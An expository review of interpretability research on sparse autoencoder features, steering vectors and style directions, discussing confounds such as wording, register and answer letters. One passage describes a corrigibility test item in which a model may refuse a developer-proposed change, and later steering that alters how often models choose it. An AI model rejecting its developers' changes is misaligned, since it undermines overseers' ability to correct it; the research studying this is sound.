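Features that don't respond to single tokens may still respond to a longer phrase or a writing style. Ma and colleagues therefore used Gemini 3 Pro to examine up to 20 of these features in each configuration. They gave Gemini the passages and tokens that activated a feature, and it proposed what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote passages that had this pattern but supposedly no reasoning, and paraphrased the original reasoning.

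A passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the feature's activation on it exceeded half the maximum on the reasoning text. A paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

None of the 248 features examined in the main configurations met the researchers' criteria for a reasoning feature. To qualify, a feature had to be active on reasoning, stay inactive on other text with similar phrases, and stay active when the wording of the reasoning changed. The table gives four examples from Gemma 3 4B.

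| Pattern that activated the feature | Counterexample without reasoning | Kind of property |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase "First, I need to" | Someone catching their breath after a run | fixed phrase |
| First-person planning, with "I need to" and "my approach" | A plan for reviewing a novel | register |
| Formal words such as "categorize" and "thoroughly" | Notes on a software update | register |
| Words such as "eggs", "birds" and "sharing" | A description of a recipe | topic |

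The second feature stopped responding when Gemini changed the plan's register by rewriting it in the third person or the passive. The third responded to a plan to "break down" a problem but not to a plan to "split the big task into smaller bits", a casual phrase with much the same meaning. The first feature follows a single phrase, which is too narrow to call a register, and the fourth follows the vocabulary of school arithmetic. Matching the two halves only for register would therefore remove some of these confounds but not others.

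### Why sparsity may favour cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why an SAE might keep a cue and lose the reasoning that goes with it. They model an activation during reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ represents a cue, such as "wait", that occurs in many chains of thought. The vector g represents everything that varies from one chain to the next, and it is spread randomly and evenly over n further directions. All the directions are perpendicular, and the dictionary contains each of them. The SAE then chooses the strengths z that minimise

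‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here W contains the dictionary directions and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute strengths. When the directions are perpendicular, the SAE reduces every strength by λ/2 and sets to zero any smaller than λ/2.

Suppose a = 1, b = 1 and λ = 0.2. The cue has a strength of 1, so it keeps 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The varied part has the same total energy (the sum of its squared strengths is 1 on average), but n directions share it, so a typical strength is only 1/√n. Ma and colleagues prove that the energy which survives is on average at most

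b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√n / (2b)

Their proof also contains the exact average, which the last column gives.

| Number of directions n | Typical strength in each | Upper bound on surviving energy | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 900 | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

With 900 directions, a strength has to be about three times its typical size to be kept at all. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the K strongest entries. With K = 10 and 900 directions, such an SAE retains at most about 19% of the varied part's energy.

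The model assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If it had one with a strength of 1, that direction would also keep a strength of 0.9. The theorem therefore shows only that SAEs would miss reasoning if it were spread this thinly, not that they do miss it. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments.

The failure in this model would occur even without sparsity. Because g averages to zero, the mean of h over many chains of thought is a·v₁, which is the cue alone. A difference of means on the raw activations would therefore find only the cue.

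### Could any feature have passed?

Neither the paper nor its ten appendices report a positive control, which would put a feature with a well-established meaning through the same tests. If Gemini could also find three French passages that failed to activate a feature for French, and three English passages that activated it, the failure of the reasoning features would mean little. Gemini could make up to 50 attempts of each kind and needed only three successes, so the procedure shows that a feature can fail but not how often it does. However, most of the 153 features covered in one appendix failed quickly, with 75% taking no more than two rounds.

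Some counterexamples are also debatable. In one passage that counts as free of reasoning, a person looks up the recommended tyre pressure and tries to work out which tyre is low, which many people would call reasoning. Some paraphrases have the opposite problem and lose the reasoning along with the wording. One original passage plans a discussion of ethical concerns about AI, but its paraphrase only states that the risks are greatest during data collection. Other counterexamples are sound. Catching one's breath after a run involves no inference, and a paraphrase that subtracts 4 stickers from 7 keeps the original calculation.

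Ma and colleagues limit their claim to single features that a contrast selects. Reasoning could be spread over many features that only work as a group, or a feature could respond both to a phrase and to reasoning. They also examined only the top 100 candidates, less than 1% of each dictionary. Ordinary web text contains reasoning too, so a reasoning feature could have ranked below this cutoff and not been tested. The experiments are good evidence that this contrast selects features that depend heavily on wording, but weak evidence about whether the dictionaries contain reasoning features.

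In a small steering experiment, Ma and colleagues strengthened each of the three top-ranked features in Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on 30 competition problems fell from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0% for two of the features and did not change for the other. Accuracy on difficult science questions fell for all three. The experiment adds little evidence because they report no comparison with random directions, so the losses may show only that strong steering disrupts the model.

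### When the words are part of the behaviour

Words such as "wait" might contribute to reasoning, because a model's output becomes part of its input, and writing "wait" may make a correction more likely. A feature that makes the model write "wait" could then cause it to change course without representing the decision to do so.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates refusals from confident wrong answers when a small model receives a question it can't answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, an SAE split this direction into features for apologies, hedges, official-sounding language and the usual opening of a refusal. Most of these are matters of register. Strengthening only the feature for the opening made a refusal opening the most likely continuation for all 30 questions tested.

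However, only about a third of the refusal openings that steering produced led to refusals. In the rest, the model went on to answer. Kazei also forced the model to begin with the same words without changing its activations, and again about a third of the answers became refusals, so steering had no more effect than the words themselves. The same comparison could test reasoning features. If steering with a "backtracking" feature corrects no more errors than inserting "wait" does, the feature probably represents the word.

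### Dictionaries trained on longer passages

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to supplying the missing positive control. Standard SAEs reconstruct the activation at every token, so their training favors features for individual words. Wang and colleagues instead trained a dictionary called Mean-Chunk on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. In a 64-token passage, a single "wait" contributes one sixty-fourth of the average.

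They looked for features that detect specific kinds of reasoning, including planning, induction and backtracking. Their contrast was stricter than the one Ma and colleagues tested because each feature had to respond more to its own kind of reasoning than to either the other kinds or ordinary text. They then tested the chosen features on rewritten passages. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without the usual cue, "wait". That word does appear in "Please wait by the entrance", which involves no backtracking.

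With the cue words removed, Mean-Chunk's feature still detected 66% of the passages with backtracking. Two token-level dictionaries detected fewer than 5%, although one of them had the best results on the original passages. All the dictionaries used the same model, the same billion tokens of the Pile and the same selection procedure, so the difference must come from what they learned to reconstruct.

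The poor results of the token-level dictionaries support Ma and colleagues, but Mean-Chunk shows that the problem doesn't affect every SAE. Mean-Chunk's feature might still fail their tests, because it missed a third of the rewritten passages and nobody had searched specifically for text that would make it fail. Even in Mean-Chunk, only 34.8% of randomly sampled features represented a concept that no simple surface rule could explain, compared with 17.2% in one of the token-level dictionaries.

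### The text behind the dictionary

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how the training text affects a dictionary's ability to represent refusal. They trained two dictionaries on the activations of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Both had 32,768 entries and used 400 million tokens, but one used text from the Pile and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. They then tried to rebuild the model's refusal direction, the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, from a few entries of each dictionary.

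One entry from the chat dictionary did better than 32 entries from the Pile dictionary. The chat dictionary's most important feature was active at the end of harmful requests. Its closest equivalent in the Pile dictionary was often active on words such as "bomb" wherever they appeared, and the Pile entry with the largest difference between harmful and harmless requests had no obvious connection with refusal. Kissane and colleagues suggest that text mentioning harm is common in the Pile, but harmful requests are too rare for the dictionary to learn an entry for them.

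A dictionary trained on the base model, which had no chat training, reconstructed the refusal direction better using chat data than the chat model's dictionary did using the Pile, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model for this task.

A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests may partly reflect differences in wording between the two lists, so a dictionary that reconstructs the direction accurately may also reconstruct those differences. The steering results are more reassuring, because removing the chat dictionary's best feature suppressed refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. But the study covers one very small model and one dictionary for each data set, so chance may explain part of the difference.

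The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend heavily on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same activations and changed only those weights. For a dictionary of about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. They recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

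In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) measured how the training text affects this agreement. They matched the features of two runs one to one and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. The models in the table were trained only on general text, so instruction datasets differed from their training data.

| Training text for the dictionary | Shared features, Pythia 1.4B | Shared features, Pythia 2.8B |
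|---|---|---|
| Text the model generated itself | 71% | 29% |
| Alpaca instructions | 71% | 22% |
| FLAN instructions | 61% | 13% |

Unfamiliar text made the dictionaries less reproducible, especially for the larger model. Text that a model had generated itself did not make them more reproducible than ordinary web text did. With Llama 3.1 8B, reproducibility was between 9% and 11% for all the data sets. Reproducibility therefore depended heavily on the model and little on the choice between suitable data sets.

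Specialised training text may still help a dictionary capture specialised concepts, but the dictionary also needs a suitable contrast. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that dictionaries trained on medical text had more specific and interpretable medical features than a general-purpose dictionary, because a general dictionary has to use its limited entries for common patterns. One of the dictionaries that Ma and colleagues tested was trained on chat and reasoning text, yet inserted tokens activated 77% of its candidates from the mathematics contrast and 59% from the general one. None of the 40 other candidates examined passed as a reasoning feature.

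The usual quality measure for a dictionary, how well it reconstructs activations, can't establish whether a feature is dependable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* found that features for whether a question can be answered transferred inconsistently to new kinds of questions, and that an ordinary probe did better on the original kinds. Before relying on a feature, a researcher should therefore check that it appears in a second dictionary and works on a second data set.

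### Discovering differences nobody named

The results so far concern concepts researchers chose in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts researchers don't already have in mind. They accept that simpler methods usually do better at detecting a known concept or steering toward it. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, so a probe on the original has an advantage. But a probe needs labels, which researchers can only provide for a concept they have already thought of.

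In one of their examples, the goal is to find concepts that predict whether people click on a news headline. An SAE offers thousands of candidates, such as protest, economic inequality or direct requests, and a researcher can test which are associated with clicks. This long list of possible differences is useful even if the SAE doesn't contain the best detector for any of them.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the idea to comparing collections of text. For each feature, the method computes

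difference = share of documents in A with the feature − share of documents in B with the feature

and reports the features with the largest values. The researchers checked it on film descriptions from different genres and on answers that one model had given to the same questions in different tones. In comparisons of different models' answers, the method found larger differences at a lower cost than asking a language model to spot them.

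This calculation closely resembles the ranking that Ma and colleagues criticise, but the claim is different. Worked solutions do use "First, I need to" more often than web pages do, and it is correct to report that difference between the two collections of text. The mistake comes only when someone calls the feature "reasoning". Likewise, finding a feature for informal language is a success if the researcher was looking for informal language.

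Researchers could use the same method to check the contrast sets in earlier sections. Before extracting a direction for doubt, they could list the features that differ most between the two halves of the set. If contractions and apologies ranked near the top, the set would need more work. Unlike an audit with Biber's features, this check could also reveal differences in topic or layout that nobody had thought to count.

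Each label on the list still needs a test, because a language model usually writes it after looking at a few strongly activating examples. If all of those examples show backtracking with the word "wait", the label could be wrong in the way Ma and colleagues describe. A short list also doesn't prove that the two halves match, because a dictionary from another run might have contained a feature for a difference that this one missed.

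## Finding informal language and personal style on purpose

In most of the cases so far, researchers wanted to keep informality out of a direction. When informality is the target, subject matter becomes the confound. For example, text messages about parties and contracts about property differ in topic as well as formality, so a direction built from them could just as well represent parties.

In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) looked for SAE features for informal language in Gemma 2 9B. To keep the vocabulary constant, they chose words with both a standard and a slang meaning. For example, "sick" can mean ill or excellent, and "fire" can refer to a disaster or, as in "That movie was straight fire", be a compliment. A feature that responds to the word "fire" regardless of its meaning should be active in both halves of this contrast set.

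| Language | Words | Examples | Share of slang examples from the five commonest words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 130 | 2,835 | 22.6% |
| Hebrew | 18 | 4,527 | 78.5% |
| Russian | 15 | 1,259 | 58% |

People wrote all the examples, which come from sources such as film subtitles, song lyrics, forums and social media. Most of the literal examples come from the same sources as the slang ones, which should limit differences in topic and genre. The slang and literal examples use the same words with different meanings, so they still differ in subject and mood.

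### A shared core in three languages

Kialy and colleagues recorded which features were active on the chosen word and ignored the rest of the sentence. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active in the slang half of the contrast set than in the other half, as in the comparisons of text collections described earlier. They counted tokens, so a word that the model splits into two tokens counts twice. For each language, they then listed the 100 features with the largest differences, out of 131,072 in the dictionary. Nine features were on all three lists at layer 9, and ten at layer 20. About 210 features at each layer were on only one list, so most of the features that respond to slang are not shared across languages. The table shows how often the two strongest shared features at layer 20 were active.

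| Feature | English: slang / literal | Hebrew: slang / literal | Russian: slang / literal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35440 | 59.9% / 7.8% | 24.0% / 2.8% | 28.8% / 1.3% |
| 93521 | 40.7% / 1.0% | 13.4% / 0.3% | 43.0% / 1.0% |

To see how much overlap chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels within each language 10,000 times. Across these shuffles, the three lists shared 0.74 features on average and never more than seven.

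Shuffling does not rule out effects from how often each word appears in the two sets. Suppose one word makes up 30% of the slang examples and 10% of the literal ones. A feature that responds to this word in any sense would respond to 20 percentage points more of the slang examples than of the literal ones. The Hebrew, Russian and English lists all include a word for "fire", so a multilingual feature for fire could rank high in all three languages for this reason. Shuffling the labels separately for each word would test for this. The two features in the table probably don't have this problem, because they rarely respond to literal uses, and a feature for a word would respond to those too.

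### Steering in languages the researchers had not used

Kialy and colleagues next averaged the directions of the ten features, scaled the result to length 1 and added it at layer 20 while Gemma completed 20 openings, such as "In my opinion, the movie was...". They did this in nine languages at six strengths, from −150 (formal) to 100 (informal). Six of the languages had not been used to find the features: German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic.

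GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1. The correlation between steering strength and formality ranged from −0.40 to −0.51 in the three original languages, and from −0.33 for Georgian to −0.51 for Japanese in the new ones. In the new languages, average formality fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal. Directions built from random features had almost no effect in English or German, the only languages where the researchers tried them.

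About 90% of the completions stayed in the intended language. Most of the others switched to English, and switches were more common with informal steering. The correlations include the completions that switched, so English slang may explain part of the drop in formality. It can't explain most of the drop, because more than 95% of the Japanese and Russian completions stayed in their own language, and the effect in those two languages was as strong as in any other.

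GPT-4o-mini's formality ratings are a bigger concern. One fluent speaker per language rated 30 completions in each of four languages, and the model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.80 in German, 0.77 in English, 0.47 in Hebrew and only 0.37 in Russian. Nobody checked its ratings in the other five new languages. Random rating errors would weaken the steering results, but a consistent bias, such as treating enthusiasm as informal, could create an apparent effect.

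### Informality or slang

The features might represent informal language in general or only a class of slang words. The way the researchers found them suggests slang. One of the literal examples, "I think I better go home before I'm sick", is conversational. If both halves of the contrast set are casual, a feature for casual text responds to both and drops out of the ranking, leaving features for slang within casual text. The word lists also support the slang interpretation, since the two strongest features make words such as "dudes", "vibes" and "swag" more likely.

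The steering results suggest that the direction represents tone more broadly, not just slang words. With formal steering, the model continued "Yo, that party was" with "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people", which changes the tone as well as avoiding slang. The Russian and Hebrew completions used expressions native to those languages, so the direction is unlikely to be a list of English words.

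A third possibility is that the features partly represent casual enthusiasm. "Fire" and "sick" are both praise in slang, the two strongest features also promote "coolest" and "awesome", and most of the 20 openings invite an opinion. Kialy and colleagues accept that their two halves differ in emotion and social stance as well as meaning. They describe the features as strongly associated with informal register but not free of content.

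Biber's features could help separate these explanations. If steering also made the model use more contractions and omit "that" more often when explaining how to change a tyre, informality would be the better name. But the study reports only an overall formality score, and its openings are mostly of one kind.

### When an author's topics stand in for style

The same confound is stronger for personal style, because people keep returning to their own subjects. A model that matches two texts about sailing by the same author may have detected only the shared topic. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023) cites a model that used only content words and still reached an AUROC of 0.95 on a benchmark meant to test authorship across topics.

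Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) made an early attempt to prevent this in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*. They trained the language model RoBERTa to give similar representations to Reddit comments by the same person. Each training example contained a starting comment, another by the same author, and a third by somebody else. They varied only the source of the third comment. The table gives each model's AUROC for telling same-author pairs from different-author pairs.

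| Source of the other author's comment in training | Test: anywhere | Test: same forum | Test: same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on Reddit | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Same forum | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Same conversation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The model trained without any control has the best score in the table, but it does little better than chance when both authors discuss the same topic.

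The control doesn't remove the link between topic and author, though. In the third row, the two comments in every different-author pair came from the same conversation, compared with 27% of same-author pairs. A model could therefore use a shared topic as a sign of *different* authors. Wegmann and colleagues argue that their model did not, because a model that did should do much better on the same-conversation test than on the others. Content can also still give away authorship under this control. If one comment mentions "my husband" and another in the same conversation mentions "my wife", they probably have different authors, whatever their style.

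A further test measured whether the model matched sentences by style or by content. In an invented example, the model is given "gonna be late, sorry" and has to choose between "I shall be late and I apologise" (same content) and "that film was kinda dull" (same style). RoBERTa chose the match in style 5% of the time before the extra training, up to 24% after training without a control, and 42% after the best training with comments from the same conversation. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best model matched on content more often than style.

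When Wegmann and colleagues grouped comments by this model's representations, the groups differed in details such as a missing final full stop, a lower-case "i", and straight or curly apostrophes. These may be consistent writing habits, but the type of apostrophe can also depend on the writer's phone.

### A separate contrast for each aspect of style

Personal style has many parts, and a single contrast mixes them. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) built a separate direction for each of seven aspects: tone, diction, perspective, structure, figurative language, syntax and surface features. For each aspect, a language model rewrote a text in an author's style to reverse that aspect while keeping the meaning, for example by making figurative language literal. To get each direction, the researchers subtracted the rewrite's average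 activation from the original's.

Because the content is the same on both sides, topic should mostly cancel. Whether the other aspects of style cancel depends on the rewrites. For each aspect, GPT-4.1 rated 200 rewrites on how much every aspect had changed. The middle column of the table shows how often the intended aspect changed the most. The last column shows how close steering with each aspect's direction alone brought new text to the author's style, measured with Wegmann and colleagues' representations.

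| Aspect | Intended aspect changed most | Style score |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (diction) | 98.5% | 0.310 |
| Tone | 93.5% | 0.427 |
| Syntax | 87.0% | 0.333 |
| Perspective | 63.5% | 0.403 |
| Figurative language | 50.5% | 0.463 |
| Structure | 25.5% | 0.399 |

A rewrite can easily change a few words and nothing else, but it is hard to reorganise an argument without changing its sentences. The direction called "structure" is therefore mostly a mixture of aspects. The three aspects that the rewrites isolated worst still steered better than vocabulary and syntax, possibly because they changed several things at once. A mixture may be an advantage for imitating an author, but it is a serious problem for finding out how a model represents structure.

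All the directions were broadly similar. Tran and colleagues call the shared part an authorship backbone, but acknowledge that some of it may come from the habits of the model that wrote the rewrites. Those habits appear on the same side of every contrast, so they would end up in every direction.

After the researchers removed the shared part, 60% of the pairs of directions had a negative cosine, which they interpret as conflict between aspects. Some of these negative cosines follow from the arithmetic. If we subtract the average from n vectors and the remainders have equal length, their mean cosine must be −1/(n − 1), which is −0.17 for seven vectors. Removing a principal component is a slightly different operation, but it has a similar effect when the vectors all point roughly the same way.

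The steering results are better evidence that the remainders matter. Steering with the shared part alone gave a style score of 0.267. Adding the remainders raised it to 0.339, and subtracting them lowered it to 0.153. Steering with the remainders alone moved the text away from the author's style. Combining four aspects gave the best score, 0.485, but figurative language alone reached 0.463.

### Two style vectors at right angles

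*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of getting a style vector from three abstracts by the same researcher. For the hand-built vector, Popp and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write a neutral abstract for each paper from an outline, then subtracted the neutral abstract's activations from those of the real one. For the learned vector, they trained a second network to predict from the three abstracts a vector that would make Qwen reproduce the author's real writing.

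A classifier then tried to identify the author of each abstract that the steered model wrote.

| Abstracts | 203 authors used in training | 328 new authors |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 22.9% |
| Hand-built vector | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Learned vector | 35.0% | 28.4% |
| Author's real abstract | 53.2% | 41.5% |

The 31.0% in the first row comes from content, since the unsteered model had no information about the author. On the 203 familiar authors, the hand-built vector added seven correct identifications and the learned vector added eight. Yet the two vectors were almost perpendicular at the three layers where Popp and colleagues compared them, with an average cosine between −0.03 and −0.05. The learned method normally steers all 36 layers, but it still reached 34.0% when restricted to those three.

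Popp and colleagues conclude that at least two unrelated directions can support style, and that nobody should treat the extraction of a vector as a search for *the* style direction. The result does undermine that label for either vector, but there are several ways it could have come about:

- The vectors may work by different routes. One might change the length of sentences and the other the vocabulary, and either change could make an abstract look more like the author's.
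- They may share a small component that does all the work. If a fifth of each vector's length lay along a common direction, this would add only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the cosine.
- Neither may be specific to an author. The hand-built vector subtracts machine-written text from human text, and the training of the learned one rewards human-like abstracts, so both could simply make Qwen write more like a person.

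Popp and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the last possibility. Steering with a different author's vector would test it. If that vector improved identification of the intended author just as much, the gain would not come from personal style.

### Is an author's style a register?

Grieve (2023) argues in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis* that register and personal style, which we have so far treated as different things, largely coincide. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, can often identify authors by how frequently they use words such as "the" and "was". The usual explanation is that everyone has an idiolect, a personal dialect. But dialect researchers compare different ways of saying the same thing, such as "trunk" and "boot", and Grieve points out that "the" and "of" have no such alternatives. Their frequencies depend on what a writer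 is trying to do, which is also how linguists explain differences between registers.

Grieve tested this on 260 opinion articles from the *Daily Telegraph*, half by William Hague and half by Charles Moore, who have similar backgrounds and wrote for the same readers. One analysis used the 50 most common function words and the other used 66 of Biber's features. The main dimension of each analysis separated the two writers, with more than 90% of each man's articles on his side, and scores on the two dimensions had a correlation of −0.90 (the sign is arbitrary). Moore used more past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, while Hague used more nominalisations and more "will" and "would". Grieve interprets this as a contrast between narrative and exposition.

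If Grieve is right, a researcher who subtracts Hague's activations from Moore's will get a direction for storytelling, and matching the two halves for register will remove much of the style the researcher wanted to find. However, "was" is a past-tense verb and "he" is a third-person pronoun, so the two analyses partly count the same things and their agreement is less surprising than it looks. Two columnists are also a very small sample, and Grieve calls for more research, including on how much a single author's register varies.

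The main rival account comes from Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, who argue that each person has an individual grammar. Their method computes

λ = probability of the text under the author's grammar / probability under the grammar of a reference population

and it did better overall than seven other methods on twelve data sets. This is not a direct reply to Grieve, and it doesn't settle the matter, because a model of someone's habitual word sequences would also capture their habitual register. Wang's survey sets out both accounts without choosing between them. It proposes comparing different writers within one register and following the same writers across several.

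Yadav, Jiang and colleagues' *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) provides some of the evidence on single authors that Grieve asked for. They modelled the styles of 40,000 authors from Reddit, novels, mailing lists and Wikipedia, describing each author as one or more clusters of texts. A single cluster was the best fit for only 21% of the author models, while two to four were best for 61% and five or more for 18%. Some of the extra clusters may reflect an irregular spread of texts rather than distinct styles, but the extra clusters also made it easier to identify who had written a new text.

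Averaging an author's texts into a style vector can produce a style the author never uses. Suppose someone writes half their texts casually, at 0 on a formality scale, and half formally, at 10. The average is 5, and steering toward it would imitate neither style.

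## Steering with paired answers and word lists

Style vectors usually come from whole texts, which can differ in many ways at once. Multiple-choice questions allow a tighter contrast because two copies of a question can be identical except for the answer. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built steering vectors from such pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* and called the method CAA.

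One of their items concerns corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it. In it, the developers would like the model to use more slang and less formal language, and the model is asked whether it consents. Answer A accepts the change and answer B rejects it.

The researchers ran the model on each item twice, once with "A" as the answer and once with "B", and recorded the activation at the letter. The steering vector is the average difference over N items:

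v = (1/N) Σ [a(item, letter of the corrigible answer) − a(item, other letter)]

Both halves of this item contain the same sentence about slang, so the register gap is close to zero. But the answer letter differs in every pair. If the corrigible answer were always A, v would mix consent with the difference between "A" and "B", much as the doubt direction mixed doubt with formality. Making A the corrigible answer in half of the items cancels the letter difference in the average.

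In Panickssery and colleagues' plots, the activations always formed separate groups for the two letters. From about a third of the way through the model, they also separated by behaviour. Steering Llama 2 13B with v raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. The same method hardly changed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user (0.63 before and 0.60 after).

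### Steering that backfires

Averages like these hide a lot of variation. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested CAA on 40 data sets and two models. For each question, they measured how the gap between the two answers' scores changed with steering strength. In several data sets, steering moved the gap in the wrong direction for almost half of the questions.

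Tan and colleagues randomised the answer letters, but the letters still affected steering. In the corrigibility data set that contains the slang item, the vector worked better when the corrigible answer was B. In another data set, steering worked better when the desired answer was A. Balancing the letters removes them from the vector, but the model's response to the vector can still depend on which letter marks the desired answer.

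Later researchers looked for ways to predict these failures. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 7B on 36 data sets and found that steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across data sets. Two properties of the training data predicted better steering: directional agreement, which is the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference, and how well the two halves of the pairs separated along the steering vector. In a later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that steering is unreliable for behaviours that no single direction represents well.

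A consistent confound can raise directional agreement too. Suppose the behaviour contributes a difference of 1 to each pair and the answer letter contributes a perpendicular difference of 3. If the desired answer is A in half the pairs and B in the rest, the letter's contribution changes sign between the two halves, so each pair has a cosine of only 0.32 with the average. If the desired answer is always A, every pair has a cosine of 1 with the average, so the worse contrast set scores higher.

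The model's initial preference between the answers also affects steering. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports experiments in which a fixed vector, built to favour correct answers, favoured whichever answer the model already considered more likely, even when it was wrong. This could explain some of the cases where steering backfired, and it resembles the confusion of truth with likelihood in lie detectors.

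### Steering toward a meaning or a letter

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors with one assignment of letters to answers and tested them with others. Most of their tests used NormBank, a data set that labels behaviour in a given situation as taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer.

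Their prompt describes the situation, lists A as taboo, B as normal and C as expected, and ends with "Answer:". The researchers averaged the activations at that point for each kind of situation, then subtracted one average from another, for example taboo from expected. The prompts don't include an answer, but a model that classifies the situations correctly is about to write C in the expected half of the contrast set and A in the taboo half.

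Gao and colleagues then kept the vector fixed and changed which letter stood for each label. If A now means expected, B taboo and C normal, a vector for the meaning "expected" should make A more likely, while a vector for the old letter should still favour C. The table gives two effects, averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three contrasts between labels. Each effect is the change in the log-likelihood of one letter relative to another. The letter effect uses the letters that the two labels had during extraction, and the meaning effect uses the letters they have in the test.

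| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Letter effect | Meaning effect | Meaning effect if only the letter mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (as in extraction) | 4.63 | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 | 0 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 | 0 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 | −1.54 |
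| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 | −1.50 |

The first row, which is the usual test, can't separate the two effects. In the other five rows, the letter effect is always larger. The last column is a simple calculation, not a published result, based on the assumption that each vector raises one old letter and lowers the other by the same amount. The measured meaning effects are mostly above these values, so the vectors seem to carry some meaning too.

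In this test A was always in the first row of the list, so the vectors might have followed the row instead of the letter. A larger test varied the meanings, the order of the rows and the symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z or 1/2/3) independently. Suppose X means expected, Y taboo and Z normal, and the prompt lists them in the order Z, X, Y. A vector built to favour "expected" could then favour X because of its meaning, Z because it comes third in its series, as C did, or Y because it is in the third row.

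| Model | Meaning | Place in the series | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The position effect thus depends on a symbol's place in its series, such as first in A/B/C, rather than its row on the page. Meaning had the largest effect only in Qwen. The position effect was much weaker with new symbols. In Mistral it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits, so it depends heavily on the original letters.

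### A small component with most of the effect

Gao and colleagues also looked for the part of the vector that causes the position effect. For each pair of letters, they computed the gradient of the difference between the letters' scores, which shows the change in activation that most quickly favours one letter over the other. Depending on the model, 4 to 16 dimensions captured most of these gradients. The part of the vector inside these dimensions had 15.4% of its squared norm but kept 96.3% of the position effect, while the rest kept 1.0%.

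This split is partly expected, because the researchers chose the dimensions for their influence on the letters, and the test also measures meaning through letters. The rest of the vector could therefore influence free text without affecting the test results.

Taking the activation earlier, before the question and options, almost removed the position effect, which fell from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale. But the meaning effect also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007, so the earlier vector avoided the confound mainly because it had little effect overall. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) also found that steering success depends strongly on where researchers collect the activations. It explains this by proposing that steering works through what the model is about to do, not through what the text has already expressed. At the end of a multiple-choice prompt, the model is about to write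 an answer letter.

Whether the letter or the meaning had the larger effect depended on the data set. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the position effect was larger on average under all five new assignments, although meaning again had the larger effect in Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions as bad, ok or good, meaning had the larger effect under all five.

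The choice of layer may explain part of this difference. For Social Chemistry, Gao and colleagues steered three of the four models about halfway through their layers, rather than three quarters of the way through as for the other data sets. On NormBank, the meaning effect was also larger when they steered halfway through (0.126) than three quarters of the way through (0.065).

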